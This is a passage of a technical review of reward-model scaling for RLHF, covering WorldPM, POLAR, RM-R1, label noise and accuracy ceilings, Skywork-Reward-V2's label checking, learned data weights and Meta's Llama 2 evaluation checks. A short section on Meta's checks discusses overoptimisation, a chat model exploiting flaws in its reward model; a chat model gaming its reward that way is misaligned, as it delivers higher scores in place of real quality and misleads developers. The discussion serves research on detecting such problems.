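On AlpacaEval, WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after only 0.6 million pairs, 4% of the data. On Arena Hard, it kept improving until 10 million pairs. Arena Hard's judge is told to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective. WorldPM chose shorter and shorter answers as training went on, which suited Arena Hard better. A developer's estimate of how much data is useful could therefore differ about 17-fold between the two benchmarks.

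A reward model can also be trained on forum votes first, then on purpose-made comparisons. The team trained reward models on each of three preference datasets, of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, with and without WorldPM as the starting point. The table gives results for the 72-billion-parameter models, first without WorldPM and then with it. The first four rows are accuracies with style control, and the last is the AlpacaEval score when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers.

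| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 60.3 → 63.4 | 60.0 → 63.7 | 65.5 → 66.3 |

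WorldPM's benefit mostly shrank as the purpose-made dataset grew. On Chatbot Arena votes, it added 1.9 points to a model trained on 7,000 pairs but only 0.8 to one trained on 800,000. Training on the 800,000 pairs alone gave 68.1% accuracy, compared with 66.7% from training on 15 million forum pairs and then 7,000 purpose-made ones. The gap was slightly wider on mathematics, at 79.4% to 77.2%. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, but they suggest that forum votes are a poor substitute for a large collection of chat comparisons.

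Starting from a version of WorldPM trained on 5 million pairs produced most of the gain. Beyond 5 million, accuracy on objective questions improved fairly steadily, while the other measures fluctuated.

Finally, they trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's in-house preference data, one starting from WorldPM and one not, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. With the WorldPM-based reward model, QwQ-32B scored higher on in-house tests of coding (64.5 vs. 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 vs. 73.5), but only slightly higher on open-ended questions (71.4 vs. 70.3). These tests followed Arena Hard's method, so the scores reflect the preferences of a language-model judge. Still, the gain in writing suggests that forum data can help chat training even after it has stopped improving direct predictions of people's preferences.

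### A scaling law without human labels

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, avoided the shortage of preference labels by pre-training on a different question: did the same model write these two answers? They sampled answers from a large pool of language models, which they treated as policies. For each prompt $p$, they took two answers from policy A and one from policy B, and trained the reward model to score the matching pair higher:

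$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big)$$

This method, called POLAR, can generate training data limited only by the developer's computing power, because the labels come from a record of which model wrote each answer. A shorter stage then teaches the reward model human preferences. Annotators rank three answers to a prompt, and the model learns that the second-best answer is closer to the best than the worst one is. To score an answer, POLAR therefore also needs a good reference answer to the same prompt.

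Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted power laws to their loss on held-out data:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ the amount of computation. The fits are close, with $R^2$ values of 0.989 and 0.991. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling the computation lowers it by 2.3%. However, the largest model was only 20 times the size of the smallest, and the first formula predicts that the loss falls by about 12% over that range. Over such a small range, a power law would be hard to tell apart from a logarithmic curve like those fitted to accuracy in earlier studies.

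These laws describe how well a reward model recognises answers from the same policy, so they do not show that accuracy on human preferences will keep rising. Human preferences are a different target, with less consistent labels. If annotators picked the better answer 80% of the time on every pair, no reward model could get its average loss on their choices below 0.50, but the fitted curves have no such limit.

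Even on a single task, loss can fall while accuracy stays the same, because a reward model can lower its loss by widening the score gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly. POLAR's laws predict that each doubling lowers loss by 2% to 3%, which is small enough to come from wider gaps alone.

POLAR's results show that a reward model's loss, its score on preference tests and the gains it brings to a chat model do not always improve together. If the scaling law for parameters holds beyond the range Dou and colleagues fitted, the 7-billion-parameter version should have about 6% lower loss than the 1.8-billion one. The two scored about the same on tests of human preference. But when Dou and colleagues used them to train a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, the larger reward model raised the chat model's average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while the smaller one raised it to 52.7.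 For two other chat models of similar size, the larger reward model's advantage was only about 0.6 points.

POLAR also beat a version of WorldPM ten times its size on preference tests, by 5.8 points on average. Part of that lead may come from the reference answers POLAR is given. Dou and colleagues also gave them to the competing reward models, but those models had not learned to use them.

### Does a larger reward model help?

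Anthropic's formula gave about half a point of accuracy for each doubling of parameters. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared published reward models on three benchmarks and found a less regular pattern. The InternLM2 and Skywork models in the table are ordinary reward models that output a score. The RM-R1 models, which Chen and colleagues trained, write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers.

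| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| Skywork | 8 billion | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Skywork | 27 billion | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 |
| RM-R1 | 7 billion | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| RM-R1 | 14 billion | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| RM-R1 | 32 billion | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

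The smaller InternLM2 and Skywork models scored higher on average than the larger ones, although the two InternLM2 averages were nearly equal. In both families, the larger model scored higher on RewardBench but much lower on RMB. A developer who looked only at RewardBench, long the most popular of these benchmarks, would have concluded that size helped. The Skywork pair is also a poor test of size because the smaller model is built on Llama 3.1 and the larger on Gemma 2.

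RM-R1 improved with size on all three benchmarks. Its average score rose from 73.9 to 81.2 as it grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, or about 3.3 points per doubling. For chat prompts, RM-R1 writes grading criteria and applies them. For mathematics and coding, it solves the problem itself before judging the answers, so a larger model's better problem-solving directly helps it judge them. This fits WorldPM's finding that larger models gain most on questions with correct answers.

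Chen and colleagues also found that their training improved larger models by a greater percentage. They drew a straight line through the three sizes and extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters, but trained no models of those sizes. The 14-billion-parameter version also became more accurate when it could write up to 8,192 tokens before deciding, instead of 512. Letting a smaller model reason for longer may therefore provide some of the gain that seems to come from size.

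The choice of base model can matter as much as the model's size. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the same small dataset. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%.

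The base model's earlier training also had a large effect. A reward model built on plain Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 72.9, while one built on an instruction-tuned version scored 84.2. The score fell to 81.6 when the starting model had also gone through preference training, and to 80.2 when reinforcement learning was added. The Chinese CHEEMS project found no significant difference between plain and instruction-tuned starting points. Dataset size may explain the disagreement, since the CHEEMS dataset was larger and Ahrabian and colleagues caution that larger training sets might change their results.

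### Scaling results from 2026

Newer experiments often replace human annotators with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose judgements count as correct. This makes labels cheap and removes disagreement between annotators, but the results show how well one model can imitate another. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. A square-root-logarithmic curve fitted the results well across model sizes and levels of label noise, but the experiment measured how much reward rose after optimisation, not accuracy on held-out pairs. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts.

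Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that pick the better of two stories instead of scoring each one. Their gold model, which had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories, agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used each one to train a story-writing model with 4 billion parameters. They then used the gold model to compare the resulting stories and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Among reward models that answered without reasoning first, those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced story-writers with peak ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719. Enlarging a reward model can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the model it trains.

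The pattern was less regular among judges that reasoned first, with the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperforming the 14-billion one. At every size, these judges agreed with the gold model on held-out pairs more often than judges that didn't reason, but the story-writers trained with them usually got lower ratings. Raychev and colleagues note that the gold model itself answers without reasoning and comes from the same model family as the judges, so it may favour judges that resemble it. When they asked a different language model to compare stories from writers trained with each kind of judge, its choices were split almost evenly.

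Human feedback may not stay as scarce as the use of these substitutes suggests. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on feedback from everyday conversations with chatbots, without any annotated preference pairs. These models matched or beat conventional reward models on several benchmarks. Such conversations are plentiful, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test how accuracy would change at a much larger scale.

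## What limits accuracy, and when do better labels beat more labels?

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be, no matter how much data it is trained on. Within that limit, more comparisons can make up for random mistakes in the labels, but they reinforce mistakes that annotators share. A developer who wants a more accurate reward model therefore needs to know which kind of mistakes the labels contain before paying for more labels.

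### The best possible score

Suppose a reward model has learned the true scores exactly. On each test pair it picks the answer with the higher score, and under the Bradley-Terry model an annotator makes the same choice with probability $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the true scores. The highest accuracy that any reward model can expect is the average of this probability over the test pairs:

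$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(|\Delta|)\big]$$

The table shows this calculation for a test set with equal shares of pairs at three gaps. It also shows how often the majority of three annotators would choose the better answer, and how often two annotators would agree.

| True gap | One annotator picks the better answer | Majority of three picks it | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% | 50% |
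| 1 | 73% | 82% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Average | 72% | 79% | 63% |

A perfect reward model would score 72% on this test, so one that scored 70% could gain at most two more points. More careful annotation would raise this ceiling. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who choose the better answer with probability $\sigma(\beta|\Delta|)$, where $\beta$ measures annotation quality. At $\beta = 0$ they guess, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach perfect accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 would lift the ceiling in the table from 72% to 82%.

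Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of where the ceiling lies on real data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and Shen and colleagues cite a figure of 76% for OpenAI's summarisation data. These figures are often read as ceilings, but a reward model can beat them. Two annotators can disagree because either one made an unusual choice, whereas a perfect reward model only misses when the one annotator it must predict did so. If annotators judge pairs independently and agree on a share $a$ of them, the ceiling satisfies

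$$a \;\le\; A_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If people agree on 73% of pairs, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 73% and 84%. If they agree on 76%, it is between 76% and 86%. The ceiling is at the top of the range when every pair is equally hard, and at the bottom when some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin flips.

Noise in the test labels also hides accuracy when one answer really is better and the annotator simply recorded the wrong one. If a reward model picks the better answer with probability $a$, and a random share $f$ of test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is

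$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

If a reward model's true accuracy is 90% and a quarter of the test labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. This noise halves every improvement, so a rise in true accuracy from 90% to 94% would be measured as 70% to 72%. A gain that small can be indistinguishable from sampling error in a test of a thousand pairs. Collecting three labels for each test pair is an affordable remedy, because test sets are much smaller than training sets.

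### Clear pairs and close pairs

Touvron and colleagues broke down the accuracy of each Llama 2 reward model by how strongly annotators had preferred the chosen answer, and found that accuracy depends heavily on the gap between the two answers.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
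| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model's 54.7% accuracy on the closest pairs is about what a perfect model would score on pairs with a true gap of 0.2. The model may have been close to the highest accuracy possible on these pairs, or it may have missed differences that several annotators would have agreed on. Accuracy against a single label per pair cannot distinguish these cases, but collecting more labels on the same pairs could. Agreement near 50% among annotators would mean there was little left to predict.

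Touvron and colleagues wrote that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the chat model. They expected close pairs to be difficult because the choice depends on subtle details and the annotator's taste, and they noted that annotators agree more often on distinct pairs. Mistakes on distinct pairs also lose more quality. For example, two reward models could each rank 270 of 300 pairs correctly, with 100 pairs at each of the three gaps in the earlier example. One makes all 30 mistakes at a gap of 0.2, and the other makes them all at a gap of 2. If a developer always keeps the answer with the higher score, the first model's mistakes lose 6 units of quality in total and the second's lose 60, although both models are 90% accurate.

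Close pairs still matter in best-of-N sampling, where the last few candidates may all be good, but one annotator's choice on such a pair carries little information. A developer can ask several people about the same pair and train on either the majority choice or each person's choice as a separate example. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tries both. Separate examples preserve the strength of the preference. If two of three annotators choose answer A, the loss on that pair is lowest when A scores log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the other answer, whereas training on a single majority label would keep pushing the scores apart.

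### Random mistakes average out

A reward model can learn the right order even from quite noisy labels. Suppose people would choose the better answer with probability $p$, but a random share $f$ of the recorded choices are flipped. The better answer then wins in the data with probability $f + (1-2f)p$. With $p$ at 73% and $f$ at 25%, this is about 62%. Because the better answer still wins more often than not, a reward model with enough data learns the right order, but the reward gap it learns between the two answers shrinks from 1 to about 0.47.

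Randomly flipping a fraction $f$ of labels multiplies the signal in each label by $1-2f$, while the randomness stays about the same on close pairs. Matching the precision of clean labels therefore takes roughly $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many comparisons. This is 1.6 times as many with 10% of labels flipped, 4 times with 25%, 6 times with 30% and 25 times with 40%. By this estimate, a label from a process with 10% random errors is worth four from a process with 30%, so paying up to four times as much for it would make sense.

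Shen and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in their four datasets. Accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, and the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased, as the calculation above would suggest. With 30% flipped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best held-out accuracy. These percentages understate the damage, because guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it means scoring about 55%. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where the original labels may already have been noisier.

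Annotators make more errors on close pairs, so errors in real data are rarely spread evenly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* simulates this pattern with Bradley-Terry labels, 33.6% of which differ from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend still holds, though the fit is slightly looser, and the researchers suggest that more samples are needed to average out the noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a theoretical result that moderate noise doesn't necessarily prevent learning if the data is well structured.

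### Shared mistakes do not

Collecting more labels doesn't correct a mistake that annotators share. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 in true quality, but annotators also like long answers, and the extra length adds 0.8 to the long answer's score. They then favour the long answer by 0.3 and choose it about 57% of the time. A reward model trained on 100 comparisons may not pick up this preference, because the sampling error is about five percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons the error falls to half a percentage point, and the model reliably learns to score the worse answer higher.

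Held-out accuracy doesn't show this when the same annotators label the test pairs, because a reward model that learns their preference for longer responses becomes more accurate on the test. A rising curve such as Meta's could therefore come partly from predicting annotators' quirks better, as well as from judging quality better.

*WildReward* takes its training labels from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, in which users often react to an answer in their next message. A language model sorted these reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no clear view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers relabelled some of the neutral cases as implicit approval and discarded the rest, which left 186,000 labelled answers. They then trained the reward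 model to predict the level of satisfaction with each answer.

Users also complained when the chatbot was right to refuse a harmful request. The researchers found 572 such complaints and corrected the labels, changing about 0.3% of the dataset. They then trained 4-billion-parameter reward models with and without this correction and compared them on part of RM-Bench.

| Test pairs | Without correction | With correction |
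|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, where refusing is right | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary prompts, where answering is right | 97.0% | 72.0% |

Without the correction, the model preferred the harmful answer on most harmful prompts. Its accuracy on them was 28.5%, far below chance, and random errors at this rate would not produce such a low score. The complaints all biased the labels in the same direction, and collecting more conversations would have brought in more complaints. The correction made the model worse at recognising when a refusal was unnecessary, but the average of the two accuracies still rose from about 63% to 81%.

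Later training on a small set of good labels may not remove a shared bias either. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified case using linear regression. The main dataset has slightly wrong labels on half of the possible inputs, and a second dataset is correct but too small to learn the task from. As the main dataset grows without limit, a model trained on all of it and then fine-tuned on the small dataset keeps some error, while the error of a model trained only on a subset chosen using the small dataset falls to zero. The proof uses data constructed to produce this contrast and assumes a perfect method for finding the subset, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

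### Checking labels at scale

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test comparing checking labels with collecting more of them. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or answers written by language models, and checked the labels in two stages.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs, in eight rounds. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, how objective the choice was and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators used the notes to judge a small share of the pairs. They could search the web, have code run or consult language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. Liu and colleagues then tested the current reward model on these human-checked pairs and looked for similar unchecked pairs, eight for each wrong prediction but only one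 for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that humans had checked.

The second stage used no human annotators. Its main filter kept a pair if the original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The two stages together left 26 million pairs.

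In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not make the reward model better than one trained on the small starting dataset. With checked pairs, the benchmark average kept rising, and most of the gain came in the second stage, which added the most data. More data therefore helped once the labels were good enough. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the early dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

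Liu and colleagues also used a single round to test which kind of checking mattered. Filtering by language models alone raised the benchmark average by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The human gain came even though both filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered one. In a second experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar subsets under different conditions.

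| What annotators could use | Benchmark average | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The above, plus notes from language models | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full procedure, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before relabelling, reward models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators could be noise. Human labels helped here mainly when people had a way to check the answers. This may be because about three quarters of the pairs had fairly objective answers, often about facts or code, that people can verify with a search or a test run.

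The full procedure also made labels on subjective pairs more consistent. In a human check, its labels reached 93% agreement on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone and 75% and 63% for language models alone. If the disagreements were random errors, the earlier formula would make one subjective label from the full procedure worth about seven from language models alone. Part of the improvement may come from asking annotators to follow written guidelines for each pair instead of their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences. If so, the ceiling on accuracy rises partly because the labels represent fewer points of view.

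Liu and colleagues also tried to reuse the 14 million discarded pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those that appeared to be mislabelled. Adding the flipped pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Flipping random labels would only have produced more random labels, so many of the discarded pairs were probably wrong in a predictable way. They did not verify the flipped pairs in detail.

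Better labels seem to help with subjective preferences too, where WorldPM's forum votes brought no steady improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 and trained on the 26 million checked pairs matched 77.3% of votes in a Chatbot Arena test set, against 64.2% for the best earlier open models. A Qwen3 model of the same size, trained on the same pairs, reached 70.6%, so the choice of base model explains much of the lead.

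### Giving useful pairs more weight

A correct label can still be of little use if it comes from the wrong kind of task. Driss and colleagues therefore keep every training pair and learn a weight for each, which multiplies the pair's usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The method starts by weighting all training pairs equally. After some training, it measures the loss on a small, trusted target set and calculates, for each pair, how that loss would have changed if the pair had counted slightly more. It raises the weights of pairs that would have lowered the loss, reduces the others and trains again. This requires several training runs, but weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

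Their main experiment held the amount of training data constant at 155,577 votes from Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. They tested on science, mathematics and coding pairs labelled by experts or automatic checks. With equal weights, the test loss was 0.663, not much below the 0.693 of a model that gives every pair even odds. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557, which raised the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct choice from about 52% to 57%.

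The gain required 6,796 extra pairs for the target set, which a developer could have added to the training data instead. A smaller experiment compared these two uses directly. At every budget, setting aside 250 expert pairs to guide the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them. Most of these results measure loss, which can fall without accuracy rising.

Another experiment tested usefulness more directly. It ranked chat models by their average score from the reward model and compared that ranking with the one from human votes. The median rank correlation over nine splits of the data rose from 0.83 to 0.95 when the team chose the weights for this task.

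Weighting also helped with suspicious votes and AI-generated labels. Driss and colleagues mixed in up to 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results. These votes could harm the reward model, especially when they made up a large share of the data, but weighting restored its performance in almost every case. The team also had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, label Arena pairs, and its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. With equal weights, 45,000 human labels produced a better reward model than 110,000 Gemini labels, and did at least as well as both sets combined. With learned weights, the combined set did best.

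Collecting labels from more people can improve a reward model even when the number of labels stays the same. *WildReward* compares pairs of equally large datasets, one with feedback from ten times as many users as the other. The reward models trained on feedback from more users did better at each size tested. One person's habits can bias many labels in the same direction, and such biases are more likely to cancel out when the labels come from many people.

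## Why are reward-model gains taken as gains in the chat model?

Developers pay for a more accurate reward model because they expect it to give them a better chat model. Touvron and colleagues stated this expectation in the Llama 2 paper, directly after reporting that their accuracy curve was still rising. They called reward-model accuracy "one of the most important proxies" for the chat model's final performance, a proxy being something one measures in place of what one cares about. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

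1. Researchers have not settled how to evaluate a model that writes free-form text.
2. Ranking two answers has a definite right answer, namely the one the annotator recorded.
3. Developers train the chat model to raise the reward model's scores.
4. Therefore, everything else being equal, a better reward model gives a better chat model.

The passage leaves the third premise implicit, but it follows from how RLHF works. It is also the only premise about cause, since it establishes that the reward model influences the chat model. The first two explain why accuracy is convenient to measure, and they would be just as true of a reward model never used for training. The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the mistakes a more accurate reward model avoids on held-out pairs would have misled the chat model in training.

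The second premise is weaker than it sounds. A recorded label is definite, but it is usually one person's choice, and another annotator might well have chosen differently. So although it is easy to compute a percentage from the labels, they still reflect how hard it is to judge free-form text.

The claim that a better reward model produces a better chat model is nearly true by definition if "better" means that the reward model's scores are closer to human judgement on every answer the chat model might write. But developers can only measure improvement as higher accuracy on held-out pairs, and the claim that this improves the chat model is empirical and could be false.

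### What "everything else being equal" has to cover

A fair comparison of two reward models would use the same starting policy, prompts, training algorithm, KL penalty and number of training steps. A developer can control all of these, but it is harder to change a reward model's accuracy without changing its other properties.

For example, the margin that Meta added to its helpfulness model's loss raised accuracy slightly, but it also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and a larger margin pushed them further. Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in how scores are distributed. They rescaled the scores to a standard average and spread before using them in PPO, but this removes differences in overall scale, not in the shape of the distribution. A chat model trained with the new reward model could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to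 the reward model's accuracy.

Meta also combined two reward models, using the safety model's score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer that the safety model scored below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score for everything else. On Meta's safety test set, this threshold flagged 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. A more accurate helpfulness model could improve the chat model only through the answers for which its score was used.

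Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked much less well when the reward model came from a different model line than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. They concluded that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. Meta largely avoided both mismatches, since it built its reward models from chat-model checkpoints and trained them partly on its own chat models' answers. Its argument is less convincing for a developer who downloads the top reward model on a leaderboard.

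### The cost of asking people

Meta's comparison of its largest chat model with ChatGPT took about 12,500 ratings, three for each of 4,173 prompts. During development, a team has to choose among many candidate models that differ in a single training decision and often differ only slightly in quality.

Suppose two candidate chat models tie on 31.5% of prompts, as Llama 2 and ChatGPT did, and the better one wins two percentage points more often than it loses. If each prompt counts as one result, the standard error of that lead is about $0.83/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts. For the lead to be twice its standard error, the test needs about 6,850 prompts, or 20,500 ratings at three per prompt. Testing ten such candidates would take about 205,000 ratings, not far below the 249,356 comparisons that Meta's annotators produced in their busiest week.

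Held-out comparisons cost much less than ratings of a chat model's answers because a developer can reuse the comparisons. Once annotators have labelled a test set, the developer can score every new reward model on it within hours and without further annotation. Ratings of a chat model's answers apply only to that version of the model, so the next version needs new ones.

Human raters also disagree. Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. On the seven-point scale used in the Llama 2 evaluation, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was near the bottom of this range when the two models had similar win rates, as with Llama 2 and ChatGPT, and near the top when one was clearly better. Teams most often choose between candidates from the same round of development, which are usually close, so raters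 are likely to agree least on these comparisons. Adding raters may not help much, since using five instead of three in earlier trials did not significantly change Meta's results or the level of agreement.

However, the labels in a reward model's test set come from the same kind of human judgements, so disagreement is not a reason to trust accuracy more. The practical reasons to use accuracy are that it is fast, inexpensive and repeatable.

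### How Meta checked its scores

Meta used reward models as a substitute for human judgement. It treated their accuracy as a sign of how good the chat model would become, and used their scores to choose among chat models it had already trained.

Touvron and colleagues knew the risk of taking reward-model gains as gains in the chat model. They cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and checked their results in several ways.

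| Check | What Meta compared | Result | Quantities involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point ratings | Reward-model scores and human ratings of the same answers | Scores rose with ratings | Score and human judgement |
| Second reward model | Scores from Meta's own reward models and from one trained on public data | No divergence seen | Two kinds of score |
| Old and new versions | Answers from the latest and previous chat models, judged in the next annotation round | No overall figure given | Human judgement |
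| GPT-4 as judge | Answers from Llama 2 and ChatGPT | Over 60% wins for the final version | A substitute for human judgement |
| Human evaluation | Answers from Llama 2 and ChatGPT | 36% wins, 31.5% ties | Human judgement |

The zero point of reward-model scores can vary between prompts, so an average over many prompts could have been meaningless. The seven-point ratings addressed this problem. Three annotators rated each answer, and the average reward-model score rose with their ratings for both helpfulness and safety. This supports using the scores to tell good answers from bad ones, but it is weaker support for using them to choose between two candidates of nearly equal quality.

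The second reward model was a test for overoptimisation. If the chat model had only learned to exploit flaws in Meta's reward models, its scores should have risen on those models and stalled on the second one. The team saw no such gap and suggested that regular updates might be preventing it. But the second model was not fully independent of Meta's, which had also trained on public data. A shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, would have raised scores on all of them.

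The check on old and new versions was cheap because it used annotation that Meta needed anyway. When annotators compared an answer from the new chat model with one from its predecessor, their choice helped train the reward model and also helped show whether the chat model had got worse. The prompts were also new each time.

Meta's summary chart of GPT-4's choices leaves out ties. Without ties, the human ratings give a win rate of 36/(36 + 32.5), or 52.6%, compared with over 60% from GPT-4. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but some of it may come from the prompts, because GPT-4 judged responses to a separate set of 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts.

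The human result also depended on how Meta set up the evaluation. Meta gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. When Meta repeated the evaluation without giving ChatGPT the system prompt, Llama 2's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. That 8-point rise is more than twice the original gap between Llama 2's wins and losses. The evaluation also had no coding or reasoning prompts, and raters judged only the last answer in each conversation. Human evaluation is closer to what developers care about than a reward-model score is, but it is still a proxy for how useful a chat model is in practice.

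Only by reading the model's output did people find that the third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, although it was the version that overtook ChatGPT on the reward models' scores. An average score over a broad set of prompts can easily hide such a loss. The team suspected that the model was forgetting skills because it had trained only on samples from the version just before it. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions addressed the problem.

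These checks tested whether scores tracked quality, but not whether a more accurate reward model produces a better chat model. Testing that would require training at least two chat models in the same way, with reward models of different accuracy, and asking people to compare the results. Touvron and colleagues did not report such an experiment. Their reward models and chat models improved over the same months, but other parts of the training also changed. After the third version, the team added the older samples and a technique for keeping instructions in force over a long conversation, and after the fourth it added PPO. Comparing versions therefore can't isolate the reward models' contribution.

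### WebGPT's validation reward model

OpenAI had already used a reward model for evaluation in the WebGPT project. Nakano and colleagues found human evaluations noisy and expensive, so for most of their scaling experiments they used a 175-billion-parameter "validation" reward model, which they trained on a separate portion of the comparisons.

They needed a second model because a reward model's score for an answer it has selected tends to be too high. When it picks the best of 64 answers, it favours those it has overrated. Another reward model with different errors gives a less inflated estimate. The predicted score for best-of-n is

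$$R_n^{\text{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[R^{\text{val}}\Big(\underset{a \in \{A_1,\dots,A_n\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; R^{\text{train}}(a)\Big)\Big]$$

Here the original reward model, $R^{\text{train}}$, picks one of $n$ answers, and the validation model, $R^{\text{val}}$, scores that pick.

The team drew a set of $N$ answers, with $N$ larger than $n$, sorted them by the original model's score and averaged over every possible group of $n$. This was less wasteful than drawing $n$ new answers for every estimate. The answer in position $i$ from the bottom has the highest score in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ groups, and that fraction is its weight in the average. With four answers and groups of two, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

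Suppose the original model scores four answers 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the validation model scores them −0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. The table shows what each model would predict for best-of-two.

| | Original model | Validation model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of one answer | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Average score of the best of two | 1.42 | 0.87 |
| Gain | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Predicted preference for best-of-two | 63% | 58% |

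The last row shows the gain as a percentage, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. The validation model predicts a smaller benefit, mainly because it scores the top answer much lower.

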